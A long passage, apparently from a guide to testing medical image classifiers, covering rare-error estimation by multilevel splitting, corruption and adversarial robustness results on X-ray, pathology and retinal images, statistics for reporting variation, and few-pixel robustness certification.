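*PRBench* also reports the share of images that keep their correct answer in at least 99% of draws. For the ordinary network under uniform noise of up to 0.03, this share was 89.82%, while the average probability of a correct answer was 97.64%. The other 10% of images therefore accounted for most of the errors, and the network misread them in at least 14% of draws on average.

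### Splitting a rare error into common steps

*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) reduces the computation needed to measure rare errors by using multilevel splitting, a 1951 technique that expresses a very small probability as a product of larger ones.

It relies on the classifier's scores. Suppose that the correct diagnosis for an X-ray leads the next most likely one by 0.6, and that the classifier makes an error when a change reduces this lead to zero. One random change in ten reduces the lead to 0.5 or less. Of those changes, one in ten reduces it to 0.4 or less, and the pattern continues through 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to zero. There are six levels, so the probability of an error is

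$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

A few thousand samples are enough to estimate each factor, as long as the tester can produce changes that have already reached the previous level. The method does this as follows:

1. Draw N random changes and record the lead that each one leaves.
2. Keep the most damaging tenth. The smallest lead reduction among them sets the next level.
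3. Copy the survivors at random until there are N changes again.
4. Move each copy by a series of small random steps, which follow the fault distribution, and reject any step that takes the lead back above the level.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches zero, then multiply together the fractions that reached each level.

If the samples at each level were independent, about 5,400 per level would give a relative error of 10% in this example. Each small step needs one run of the classifier, so with 100 steps per sample the estimate takes about 2.7 million runs, compared with 100 million for plain sampling. With 1,000 steps, it takes 27 million, a modest reduction. The advantage grows as errors become rarer. For an error probability of one in a billion, plain sampling needs 100 billion runs, while splitting with 1,000 steps needs about 65 million.

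Webb and colleagues first tested the method on a small network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. Exact methods had already shown that the network could violate 172 of 500 specified properties. Splitting found violations of all 172, typically in about three seconds each. Plain sampling took about three minutes each and missed eight of them, even with 10 billion samples. On a much larger network for everyday photographs, the two methods' estimates agreed. Splitting took 5 to 15 minutes per estimate, and plain sampling took about an hour.

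Splitting needs a stopping point in case no harmful change exists, so Webb and colleagues set a minimum probability and report anything below it as zero. A result of zero therefore doesn't rule out harmful changes. The method works best when damage builds up gradually. A one-pixel fault may barely affect the score at most positions but reduce it sharply at a few, which leaves no intermediate levels for splitting to use. Exhaustive search is better for such faults, while splitting suits noise or faults that affect many pixels at once.

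### Blurred and discoloured tissue images

In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues applied the measure to medical images in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*. They used PathMNIST, a public collection of 107,180 images of bowel tissue in nine categories, with 7,180 of the images for testing. Following the *PRBench* protocol, they tested two common networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, on six kinds of image corruption. The table gives the probabilistic robustness for four of the six, with increases and decreases in brightness listed separately.

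| Corruption | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Changed colour saturation | 77.03% | 76.89% |
| Reduced brightness | 76.83% | 77.03% |
| Defocus | 66.03% | 72.32% |
| Increased brightness | 62.84% | 67.91% |
| Motion blur | 40.20% | 40.74% |

The study describes both networks as relatively robust to the other two corruptions, staining and pixelation. ResNet-50 was more accurate on clean images but not consistently more robust.

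ResNet-18 had a clean accuracy of 90.68% and a robustness of 40.20% under motion blur. These figures are not directly comparable, because clean accuracy covers all test images, while the *PRBench* protocol measures robustness only on images the network initially classified correctly. Multiplying the two shows that about 36% of all test images were classified correctly both before and after the blur.

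The study gives no confidence intervals. With about 6,500 initially correct images, sampling error alone could shift each ResNet-18 figure by up to 1.2 percentage points, or more if several images came from the same patient. The differences between the two networks under motion blur, saturation and reduced brightness are too small to show which network performs better. The six-point gap under defocus is more convincing, although a different training run might change it.

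The study also does not state how severe the corruptions were, so a laboratory cannot tell whether the 40% figure applies to a slight vibration of its own scanner or to a badly smeared image. Heavy blur can remove detail that a pathologist would also need, and the error then comes from lost information rather than a weakness specific to the network. None of the six corruptions resembles a few faulty pixels, so the results should not be used to estimate the effect of detector faults.

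### When nobody knows the distribution

A tester may know roughly what a fault looks like without knowing its exact distribution. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* addresses this by considering a whole set of distributions and reporting the lowest robustness that any of them produces:

$$NPPR(x) = \inf_{D \in \mathcal{P}} P_{\delta \sim D}\big(f(x + \delta) = y\big)$$

Here 𝒫 is the set of distributions the tester considers possible, and "inf" means the lowest value over that set.

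Suppose a fault is equally likely to hit any pixel, but nothing is known about its shade. The worst distribution always turns the pixel black, which causes an error whenever the fault hits one of the 128 pixels that are harmful when black, a rate of 1 in 392. If the position can follow any distribution too, the set of possible distributions includes one that always turns a harmful pixel black. The error rate is then 100%, the same as in the worst case. The tester still has to justify the set, but "any shade, at a random position" is easier to defend than one exact distribution.

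The method trains a small network to find a damaging distribution built from several bell-shaped ones. The main experiments used everyday photographs and let every pixel change by up to 16 grey levels. On pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, a ResNet-18 had a robustness of 97.21% under uniform noise and 76.29% under the learned distribution. It classified no pictures correctly under a strong suite of attacks.

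The true minimum is below 76.29%, because the search can miss worse distributions. A simpler version, in which the distribution depended only on the picture's correct label, reached 64.88% using distributions that were also available to the first version. Another version, which chose the change to each pixel directly, reached 36.92%, but the team left it out of the main experiments because it was unstable and hard to apply to large images.

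The main version also builds each change at low resolution, then enlarges it smoothly, so it is poorly suited to isolated bad pixels. A separate test in the same study used salt-and-pepper noise, which is closer to a detector fault because it turns scattered pixels black or white. At the mildest setting, the ResNet-18 kept 83.63% of its clean accuracy, and a ResNet-18 for a harder collection of photographs kept 71.61%. The corresponding figures under uniform noise were 97.21% and 95.17%, so uniform noise would have been a poor substitute for this kind of fault.

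### Faults that stay with one machine

Many estimates treat faults as independent. For example, *PROVEN* (2018), a method for calculating probabilistic guarantees, covers Gaussian noise and bounded noise that is independent from pixel to pixel. A stuck detector element violates a different assumption, that faults are independent from patient to patient, because it affects the same place in every scan until someone corrects it. Such defects are permanent and grow more numerous as a sensor ages, according to *FixPix* (2023), which proposes a way to repair them.

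Suppose that 392 X-ray machines each have one dead element at a random position, and each machine scans 10,000 patients a year. Every X-ray has 128 pixels that cause an error when they turn black, and the faults reach the network at full strength. The average error rate is 1 in 392, or 10,000 wrong diagnoses a year across all the machines. How those errors are distributed depends on whether different patients' X-rays have the same weak pixels:

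- If the weak pixels differ at random from patient to patient, each machine produces about 26 errors a year.
- If every X-ray has the same weak pixels, one machine on average misreads all 10,000 of its patients, and the others make no extra errors.

Real classifiers probably fall in between. Kügler and colleagues mapped the harmful flips in their drawings and found them clustered in particular regions, which suggests that different images can share weak spots. Those drawings were very simple, so a tester needs to check whether this holds for the classifier in question.

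The usual method draws a new fault for every image, which gives the right average error rate but hides whether a few faults cause most of the errors. The tester should instead apply each simulated fault to the whole test set and record a separate error rate for each fault. A 224 by 224 image has only 50,176 pixels, so testing each as a dead pixel on 500 X-rays takes about 25 million runs, or about seven hours at 1,000 images a second. The results show both the average error rate and whether any single dead pixel would cause errors in a large share of patients.

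Detector software usually fills in known bad pixels from their neighbours, as in the system described in *X-ray imaging detector for radiological applications* (2020). According to *FixPix*, however, some correction methods become useless when defects cluster. For a well-maintained machine, the simulation should therefore focus on new defects that the software has not yet recorded and on groups of adjacent bad pixels.

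### Random faults and deliberate attacks

The case for using probabilistic robustness in clinics is that most image faults are accidents. Zhao argues that worst-case tests are often unnecessary in benign settings, where it is enough to keep the risk of error below an acceptable level. To decide how soon to repair a detector, an engineer can multiply the frequency of a fault by the probability that it causes an error, which a worst-case rate does not provide.

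Worst-case rates can also fail to distinguish between classifiers. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* tested 12 combinations of network and photograph collection. Strong attacks left every network with at most 0.02% of its correct answers, while robustness under the learned distributions ranged from 52% to 87%. Training a network to resist every possible change also often makes it less accurate. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) argues that training it to resist most changes instead reduces this loss.

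Estimates based on random faults do not help against an attacker, who does not choose pixels at random. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that their method may be unsuitable against an effective adversary, because the harmful changes may be too rare for random sampling to find. In their medical study, Zhang and colleagues cite potential attacks as a reason for concern about diagnostic systems, but their argument for probabilistic robustness applies only to accidental corruption.

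Even an unskilled attacker who chooses at random can try more than once. For the X-ray with 128 harmful settings, one random change has a 0.001% chance of causing an error. With the 10,000 queries allowed in the earlier threat statement, the attacker has a 9.5% chance of finding at least one harmful setting, and with 100,000 queries, a 63% chance. An attacker who uses the classifier's scores to guide the search may need far fewer. Probabilistic robustness is the right measure for a threat statement with no actor, such as the stuck pixel. For the contractor who alters X-rays on an insurer's behalf, the tester should report the attack success rate, however small the random-fault error rate.

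## Measuring how the damage varies between diseases, models and scans

A success rate or a random-fault error rate describes one trained classifier on one set of images. To find out how much the rate varies with the version of the classifier, the scanner or the disease, the tester repeats the test, changing one of these at a time.

### Isolating each source of variation

| Source | What to change | What to keep the same |
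|---|---|---|
| Image | The budget, to find the smallest one that breaks each image | Classifier and attack |
| Disease and direction of error | The disease shown, and the wrong answer sought | Classifier, budget and attack |
| Network design | The design | Training images, test images and type of starting weights |
| Pretraining | Whether training starts from random weights or from a network already trained on other pictures | Design and training images |
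| Training run | The random seed used in training | Everything else |
| Attack run | The random seed used in the search | The trained classifier and the images |
| Modality | The type of scan | Design, number of diagnoses, image size and number of training images |
| Scanner | The machine | Classifier, type of patient and mix of diseases |
| Resolution | The size to which software reduces the same originals | Design, patients and the budget, measured on the stored image |

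The tester should report the spread for every source of variation except the attack run. A real attacker can restart a failed search, so an attack counts as successful on an X-ray if any run succeeds. If three runs succeed on 50, 52 and 51 of 180 X-rays, and on 60 different X-rays in total, the success rate is 60 out of 180.

The effect of scan type is the hardest to isolate. Switching from X-rays to MRI usually also changes the disease, the number of training images and the accuracy on unaltered images, so a difference between two published results rarely has a single cause.

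### Training the same network five times

The spread between training runs comes first, because any difference between two designs has to exceed it to mean much. Suppose a supplier trains a network five times, changing only the seed, and attacks each version on its own 200 images. The robust accuracies are 41, 55, 48, 60 and 46%. The mean is 50%, and the standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{(-9)^2 + 5^2 + (-2)^2 + 10^2 + (-4)^2}{4}} = \sqrt{56.5} \approx 7.5 \text{ points}$$

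Randomly drawing 200 images would produce a standard deviation of only about 3.5 points. Five equally robust versions would differ as much as these did in about one of 800 such tests, so the training probably made some versions weaker than others. If the supplier had used the same 200 images each time, chance would explain even less of the spread, because images that are easy to attack in one version tend to be easy to attack in the others.

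A hospital will install one version, perhaps the sixth. A 95% prediction interval estimates where that version's robust accuracy will fall:

$$50 \pm 2.78 \times 7.5 \times \sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{5}}$$

The prediction interval runs from about 27% to 73%. The multiplier is 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, and the 1/5 allows for error in the mean. The calculation also assumes that results follow a bell curve. A confidence interval for the mean is much narrower, at 41% to 59%, but it describes the average of many versions, not the single version a user would install. With ten runs and the same spread, the prediction interval would shrink to between 32% and 68%. A supplier who published only the best run would report 60%.

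Published spreads can be even wider. In *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*, Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (2022) trained each of five network designs ten times on each of three types of image. On skin images, a 32-layer network averaged 95.1% accuracy without an attack, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and 41.8% under PGD, with a standard deviation of 15.8 points. The prediction interval for an eleventh run under PGD would run from about 4% to 79%. The team also reshuffled the training and test images before each run, so the seed is not the only cause of the spread. But with about 300 test images per run, sampling of the test images alone would produce a standard deviation of only about 3 points.

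### Network design

Rodriguez and colleagues tested whether smaller networks resist attacks better by comparing a plain five-layer network with four versions of ResNet, the family that includes ResNet-50. They trained all five from random weights. The table gives the mean accuracy under PGD and the standard deviation over ten runs. The limits on pixel changes were 1 for chest X-rays, 0.1 for skin images and 2 for retinal scans, apparently in grey levels.

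| Network | Chest X-rays | Skin images | Retinal scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-layer network | 88.4% ± 2.3 | 92.6% ± 1.7 | 78.4% ± 10.7 |
| ResNet-8 | 15.1% ± 10.0 | 53.3% ± 10.6 | 55.9% ± 8.6 |
| ResNet-20 | 7.1% ± 9.3 | 38.2% ± 7.7 | 35.2% ± 9.3 |
| ResNet-32 | 0.4% ± 0.6 | 41.8% ± 15.8 | 38.0% ± 8.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.8% ± 1.2 | 43.6% ± 14.9 | 36.1% ± 11.6 |

All five designs had similar clean accuracy, between 95% and 97.5%. The team recommends choosing the smallest network that performs adequately.

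The five-layer network is clearly harder to break with this attack, but its size may not be the reason. It lacks the shortcut connections of a ResNet and uses larger filters. It also has about 8.5 million weights in its five main layers, so it may not have the fewest weights even though it has the fewest layers. Among the ResNets, the 8-layer version did best, while the 20-, 32- and 50-layer versions are too close to rank on skin images and retinal scans. The table shows the differences at their widest because the team chose the limits that produced the largest gap between the most and least robust networks.

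On X-rays, PGD left the five-layer network with 88.4% accuracy, and the one-step FGSM left it with 88.8%. PGD should normally lower accuracy much further than FGSM, so its gradients may have been misleading. A random search such as Sparse-RS, adapted to the whole-image budget, would help show whether the network is robust or merely hard to attack with gradients.

### How closely the attacker's network matches the target

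An attacker without access to the target classifier can prepare images on a substitute network and hope that they also fool the target. Bortsova and colleagues measured how much this depends on what the two networks have in common. They varied the network design, the training images and whether both networks were pretrained on ImageNet's everyday photographs. The table shows the target's AUROC when each pixel could change by at most about 2.5 grey levels, averaged over two attacks (FGSM and PGD) and two network designs.

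| Attacker's network compared with the target | Retinal photographs | Chest X-rays | Lymph node tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, target pretrained | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| No attack, target not pretrained | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Both pretrained, same design | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Both pretrained, different design | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Neither pretrained, same design | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
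| Neither pretrained, different design | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Neither pretrained, same design, different training images | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Neither pretrained, different design, different training images | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

For retinal photographs, the same perturbation budget can completely destroy the classifier's ranking of images or lower the AUROC by only 0.20. The AUROC fell by 0.06 when the attacker's network had a different design and half as many training images, none of them shared with the target.

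Pretraining made attacks transfer better on retinal photographs and X-rays, where it also improved performance on unaltered images. It did neither on tissue images. The team thinks pretrained networks resemble one another because they keep some of what they learned from ImageNet. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a private training set protects a pretrained classifier. In one test, the team trained target networks on a tenth of the usual retinal images and attacked them with images manipulated using networks trained on other patients. The pretrained targets' performance fell from 0.88 to 0.13 when the attacking network had the same design. Targets that started from random weights fell only from 0.61 to 0.60, but their performance was already low.

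For the contractor in the earlier threat statement, the tester should therefore run at least two transfer tests, one using a substitute model with the same public design and pretraining as the target, and one using a substitute with a different design, trained on different patients. Reporting both results gives a range for what an outsider might achieve.

### Diseases and the direction of error

An attack can also use one fixed pattern for every patient. In *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021) computed such patterns from training images and added them to unseen test images. Someone who had altered an AI service's software could apply such a pattern without running a new search for each scan.

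They tested seven network designs, limiting pixel changes to about 10 grey levels for skin images and chest X-rays and 15 for retinal scans. Their "fooling rate" is the share of all images whose predicted label changes, including images the classifier had already misclassified. The rate was 83 to 90% for skin images, 72 to 75% for retinal scans and 49 to 80% for X-rays. Random patterns of the same size changed at most about 15% of labels on skin images and 7% on retinal scans and X-rays.

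Much of the difference between diseases comes from the number of categories. The retinal test set had four equally common categories, so a pattern that pushes every scan into one of them can change at most 75% of the labels, because the other 25% of scans were already there. Every design came close to this ceiling. With two equally common categories, the ceiling for such a pattern is 50%, and two of the seven designs ended up there on X-rays.

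Those two designs, VGG16 and VGG19, also show why studies should report the direction of error separately from the fooling rate. Under a second type of budget, which limits the total change across the image, both had fooling rates just under 50%. VGG16 labelled most X-rays as pneumonia, which in a clinic would cause needless treatment. VGG19 labelled most as normal, which would miss sick patients.

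Hirano and colleagues used a single pattern to push one network towards a chosen diagnosis, and it read 92% of pneumonia X-rays as normal. None of Tsai and colleagues' one-pixel attacks on X-rays from the same collection made their classifier read pneumonia as normal. The budgets were very different, and Tsai's classifier leaned towards diagnosing pneumonia, whereas Hirano's team trained theirs on equal numbers of normal and pneumonia X-rays. A change of diagnosis that attacks fail to produce with one budget or classifier may therefore be possible with another.

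Patterns made for one network design transferred poorly to others. When applied to other designs, patterns made for Inception V3 changed about 45% of labels on skin images, but only about 10% on X-rays and 2% on retinal scans. The high rates therefore apply mainly to an attacker who has the target network or a close copy.

### Are medical images easier to attack than everyday ones?

Dong and colleagues cite four works that found attacks on medical images more severe than attacks on everyday ones. The best known is *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* by Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019). They attacked three ResNet-50 classifiers with full access to each network. Changing each pixel by at most one grey level, PGD cut accuracy from 91.0% to 0% for diabetic eye disease, from 94.0% to 0% for collapsed lung, and from 87.6% to 0.4% for melanoma.

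These results show that the classifiers were extremely fragile, though the collapsed-lung one was weak to begin with. Its AUROC was only 0.61, so its 94% accuracy was possible only if one diagnosis was far more common than the other.

The comparison with everyday images is much less secure. Ma and colleagues cited an earlier finding that targeted attacks on photographs generally needed changes of more than eight grey levels, but they did not attack a photograph classifier under the same conditions. A targeted attack has to produce one particular label, perhaps out of 1,000, while their own attacks on two-way classifiers could succeed with any error. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues later found that a typical change of 0.4 grey levels was usually enough for an attack on food photographs, which also suggests that everyday images are not reliably safer.

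Ma and colleagues also compared chest X-ray classifiers with two, three and four diagnoses. FGSM with a limit of 0.3 grey levels reduced their accuracy to 16.3%, 10.1% and 3.0%, respectively. The classifiers with more diagnoses were less accurate before the attack, but this explains little of the gap. Assuming the attack corrected no existing errors, it made about 83%, 89% and 96% of the initially correct answers wrong. But at a limit of one grey level, the three-way classifier kept slightly more correct answers than the two-way one. The added diagnoses, masses and nodules, may also be harder to recognise, so the number of diagnoses may not be the only reason the results differed.

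#### Closer comparisons

One experiment tested the same network design, VGG16, on cancer images and non-medical images. PGD, limited to changing each pixel by at most 0.004, reduced accuracy to 25.6% on lung CT, 23.9% on mammograms and 6.4% on brain MRI. Under the same attack, accuracy was 71.9% on small everyday photographs and 99.0% on handwritten digits.

The three medical modalities were probably about equally vulnerable to the attack, although MRI looks by far the most fragile. Before the attack, the CT, mammogram and MRI classifiers were wrong on 24.6%, 23.6% and 6.4% of images, and their accuracies after it were almost exactly the same percentages. This would happen if the attack reversed nearly every answer of a two-way classifier, which would also correct its wrong ones. Attack software can do this when it pushes each image away from the classifier's own answer instead of the true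 diagnosis. If that happened here, the attack succeeded on about 99% or more of the initially correct images in all three modalities, and MRI appears worse only because its classifier had fewer errors for the attack to correct.

The gap between medical and everyday images in that experiment is real, but it may partly reflect the number of categories, which was two in the medical tasks and ten in the others. Differences in image size may also have contributed, since a whole-image attack gets stronger with every extra pixel.

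Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, controlled for both. They compared seven collections of radiology images with four collections of everyday pictures and digits. All tasks had two categories, and all images measured 224 by 224 pixels. They trained the same six network designs on equally small training sets of 500 to 1,750 images. FGSM, limited to changing each pixel by at most one to eight grey levels, typically raised the loss more on the medical images.

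This is the best evidence for the claim, but it supports only the narrower claim that radiology classifiers trained on small datasets tend to be more fragile under a one-step whole-image attack. It does not cover few-pixel attacks. Bortsova and colleagues add that attacks without access to the target model may not be easy, because the changes to the images became visible before they did the most damage. They judged visibility themselves and with a similarity score, without a panel of radiologists.

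#### Competing explanations

Konz and Mazurowski attribute the difference to "label sharpness", which measures how alike two images can be while having different diagnoses. They took 1,000 images from each collection and calculated

$$K = \max_{j,k} \frac{|y_j - y_k|}{\lVert x_j - x_k \rVert}$$

where x is an image and y is its label, 0 or 1. K is therefore one divided by the distance between the two most similar images with different labels. It was typically about 2.5 times higher for medical collections. A small tumour can change the correct label of a breast scan while leaving nearly all its pixels the same, whereas a picture of a cat differs from a picture of a lorry almost everywhere. A classifier that has to separate very similar images needs a score that changes steeply between them, which gives an attacker more effect for each grey level.

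Label sharpness correlated with the rise in loss for all six designs, but the correlation ranged from 0.77 for ResNet-18 at one grey level to 0.18 for ResNet-34 at eight. The medical collections mostly had both higher sharpness and greater damage, so anything else that separates them from the other collections would produce a similar correlation. Konz and Mazurowski caution that other factors could explain the differences they found between the two kinds of image.

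Ma and colleagues offered two other explanations. The first is that complex biological textures draw the network's attention to areas unrelated to the disease. They concede that this is only a partial answer, because everyday photographs can have complex textures too. The second, which they consider more important, is that networks built for 1,000 kinds of object are too large for simple medical tasks and so react too sharply to small changes. Rodriguez and colleagues found some support for this, but their experiments changed other features of the design along with its size and included no everyday images.

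*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers*, a study of malaria microscopy, cites two more suggestions, that medical images are highly standardised and that their foreground and background have overlapping features. Both would also make images with different diagnoses look alike, so their effects are hard to separate from that of label sharpness. Researchers could test the rival explanations by training small and large networks on each of two diagnoses, one easy and one hard, using the same collection of scans.

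### Foundation models and vision-language models

Most of the results above come from networks trained for one task. Many newer systems start from a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks. Some are vision-language models, which answer written questions about an image.

*SafeMed-R1* (Pramana, Ray and colleagues, December 2025) tested such models on questions about eight types of medical image. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-4B, a small general-purpose model, as released and after fine-tuning on the medical questions.

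| Image type | As released, no attack | As released, PGD | Fine-tuned, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT | 58% | 56% | 23.6% |
| MRI | 76% | 61% | 24.9% |
| X-ray | 89% | 54% | 23.5% |
| Ultrasound | 80% | 53% | 21.3% |
| Skin images | 78% | 56% | 23.5% |
| Retinal photographs | 87% | 70% | 32.9% |
| Retinal cross-sections | 72% | 69% | 33.9% |
| Microscopy | 84% | 57% | 25.0% |
| Average | 78% | 59.5% | 26.1% |

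Fine-tuning raised average accuracy without an attack from 78% to 95.4%, but more than halved average accuracy under attack. One possible reason is that fine-tuning teaches a model the faint, easily reversed patterns that Mouton and colleagues found in medical images.

For the released model, the drop in score ranged from 2 points on CT to 35 on X-rays. All its scores are whole percentages, which suggests about 100 questions per image type. Each score would have a margin of error of up to 10 points, which makes the middle of the ranking uncertain but is too small to explain the gap between CT and X-rays. The fine-tuned model's scores are so low on every image type that they barely show which types are most vulnerable. A weaker attack would separate them better.

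Models can rank differently under accidental corruption. *MedFM-Robust* (2026) tested five vision-language models with 40 kinds of image degradation, 28 of them specific to medical imaging. When the models answered questions without extra training, accuracy fell by less than 20% for the medical models and by 54% for Gemini-2.5-flash, a general model. The benchmark did not search for the worst change to each image, so these figures show the effect of random faults, not attacks. Newer versions have since replaced the models in both studies, so a hospital would need to repeat the test on the version it plans to install.

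#### Chest X-ray encoders

*Cracks in Embeddings* (Mansur, Yadav and Mishra, 2026) tested four encoders, networks that condense an X-ray into a list of numbers that a separate classifier uses. All four use the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), in which a network learns from unlabelled images by predicting a description of hidden regions. Three were trained on medical images and the fourth, I-JEPA, on everyday photographs. The table shows the average AUROC over 14 diseases for 1,000 X-rays, at the strongest setting of each test.

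| Test | CheXWorld | X-WIN | RadJEPA | I-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| SPSA attack | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Boundary attack | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Random noise | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Increased brightness | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Increased contrast | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

Of the encoders compared, I-JEPA lost the most performance under the attacks and noise, and the least under changes in brightness and contrast, which imitate differences between scanners. A hospital's choice of encoder would therefore depend on whether it is more worried about attacks or about a new X-ray machine.

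The two black-box attacks were probably too weak to show how robust the medical encoders are. SPSA, which estimates a damaging direction from repeated queries, could change each pixel by 0.20, yet three of the four scores did not change. It was designed to change the list of numbers the encoder outputs, which need not change the diagnosis. The boundary attack, which starts with a large change and shrinks it, had only 80 queries per image, while the earlier threat statement allowed 10,000. The classifiers also performed poorly before any attack. CheXWorld's score of 0.58 could fall by only 0.08 before reaching chance, and the same encoder scored 0.70 with a different classifier on a larger set of unaltered X-rays.

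The random seed mattered for one encoder, CheXWorld. When the team retrained the classifiers on a mixture of clean and altered X-rays, CheXWorld averaged 0.616 across the tests with the first seed and 0.579 with three others. For X-WIN and RadJEPA, the standard deviation between seeds was no more than 0.001.

### Reporting the spread

An attack can have the same success rate against two classifiers that fail in different ways. Suppose it makes each classifier misclassify half its images at a limit of one grey level. The first classifier already misclassifies those images at a quarter of a grey level but still classifies the rest correctly at eight. The second starts to misclassify nearly all its images at limits between half a level and two. Slightly better image processing might protect most patients from an attack on the second classifier but would do little for the vulnerable half in the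 first.

Quantiles show how the budget needed for a successful attack varies between images. The tester attacks each image at several budgets, records the smallest one that succeeds, and reports the budgets by which the attack has succeeded on 10%, 50% and 90% of the images. For a few-pixel attack, the budgets might be 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 pixels. Images on which the attack fails even at the largest budget should stay in the calculation, recorded as "more than 20". The search may miss harmful changes, so the true budgets could be smaller.

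Images that are easy to attack may deserve attention even if nobody attacks them. In the experiment on cancer images, excluding the 20% easiest to attack raised accuracy on the remaining unaltered images by 5.9 percentage points for CT, 3.7 for mammograms and 5.2 for MRI. Images near the classification threshold are easier to flip to the wrong class and more likely to be misclassified already.

#### Comparing classifiers on the same patients

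When two classifiers are tested on the same images, the tester should compare them image by image. Suppose an attack on 180 X-rays succeeds on 60 with classifier A and 48 with classifier B, a difference of 6.7 percentage points. It succeeds on 36 with both, 24 with A alone and 12 with B alone. Treating the two results as unrelated gives a 95% interval from −2.8 to 16.1 points, so B could still be the more vulnerable. Comparing image by image narrows the interval to between 0.2 and 13.1 points, because the X-rays that give the same result with both classifiers no longer add noise.

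That calculation assumes one X-ray per patient. If patients have several, the tester should resample whole patients, as before, and calculate both success rates from the same resampled patients. The resulting interval for the difference accounts for both the pairing and the repeated X-rays. To include training variation, each repetition should also draw at random from the available training runs of each classifier, although five runs are too few to estimate that variation precisely.

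#### The worst group that matters clinically

An attack that succeeds on 33% of images overall could succeed on 70% of X-rays of small collapsed lungs taken with portable machines. The tester should report the worst result among groups that doctors would treat as distinct, such as a disease at a particular stage, an age group or a type of scanner, and should report missed disease separately from false alarms.

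Searching many small groups for the worst one exaggerates the problem. If ten groups of 30 images all have a true attack success rate of 33%, the highest of the ten observed rates will be about 47% on average, by chance. Choosing the groups before the attack and testing enough patients in each reduces this risk. If one group still stands out, a second test on new patients from that group will show whether it is more vulnerable.

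## Proving that no change of a few pixels alters the result

If an attack fails on an X-ray, a better one might still succeed, but a certificate proves that no change of a few pixels can alter the classifier's result for that image. Certificates therefore give an upper limit on the worst-case error rate, while attacks give a lower limit.

Suppose the attack succeeds on 60 of the 180 correctly read X-rays in the earlier example (33%), and proofs show that another 72 (40%) are safe. For the other 48, both the attack and the proof have failed. The worst-case error rate is therefore between 33%, if all 48 are safe, and 60%, if none is. Adding a Wilson interval at each end to allow for chance in the choice of X-rays widens the range to about 27% to 67%.

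### Calculating the lowest possible score

A verification program calculates how far any permitted change could reduce the correct diagnosis's lead in score over the others. If the lead always stays positive, no permitted change can alter the result for that image. For a linear classifier and a budget of five pixels, the program calculates the largest reduction each pixel could cause and adds up the five largest.

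Deep networks need a similar calculation at every layer, which is known as bound propagation. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, give a small example with three pixels, each of which can take any value from −1 to 1. One unit in the first layer computes

$$2y_1 - 3y_2 + 7y_3$$

For an image with the values −0.3, 0 and 0.65, the result is 3.95. Changing the first pixel can lower it by at most 1.4, the second by 3 and the third by 11.55. With a budget of two pixels, the lowest possible result is

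$$3.95 - 11.55 - 3 = -10.6$$

The program finds the highest possible result in the same way and uses both limits in the next layer. In this example, the final score cannot fall below 0.05, so it is always positive. A cruder calculation that let all three pixels change gave a lower limit of −1, which does not rule out a negative score.

Between layers, many networks replace negative numbers with zero. The program cannot represent this step exactly, so it encloses the possible results between two straight lines. This overstates their range, and the error builds up from layer to layer. An exact but slower program had already identified images that were safe, meaning that no change to a single pixel alters the result. Bound propagation alone proved 94 of 97 such images safe for one network that reads handwritten digits, but none of 94 for a larger one. It also proved none of the 219 safe images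 for three networks that classify clothing or small photographs.

### Checking many combinations at once

Bounds are tighter when fewer pixels can change, so verification programs split the problem into smaller ones. Checking every set of five pixels separately would take too long, because a 28 by 28 image has about 2.4 trillion such sets. But a proof that 50 particular pixels can take any values without altering the diagnosis also covers all 2.1 million sets of five among those 50.

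The program therefore needs a collection of larger sets that together contain every possible set of five, which mathematicians call a covering design. Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs*, illustrate the idea with seven points, labelled A to G here. Seven sets of three contain all 21 pairs:

$$ABC,\ ADF,\ AEG,\ BDG,\ BEF,\ CDE,\ CFG$$

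For two-pixel changes to a seven-pixel image, a program would need seven checks instead of 21. If the check on ABC fails, the program checks the pairs AB, AC and BC separately. If a pair also fails, a slow exact solver like the one Tjeng and colleagues used either proves the pair safe or finds a harmful change.

The most efficient covering designs exist only for certain numbers of points. Shapira and colleagues' program, CoVerD, therefore starts with a design for more pixels than the image has and deletes the extra ones. Deleting points E, F and G from the example leaves ABC, AD, BD and CD, which still contain all six pairs of the remaining points. CoVerD was on average 2.8 times faster than its predecessor at proving images safe against four-pixel changes, and 5.1 times faster for five-pixel changes. The tighter bounds from Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen typically made CoVerD about three times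 faster still on its hardest cases.

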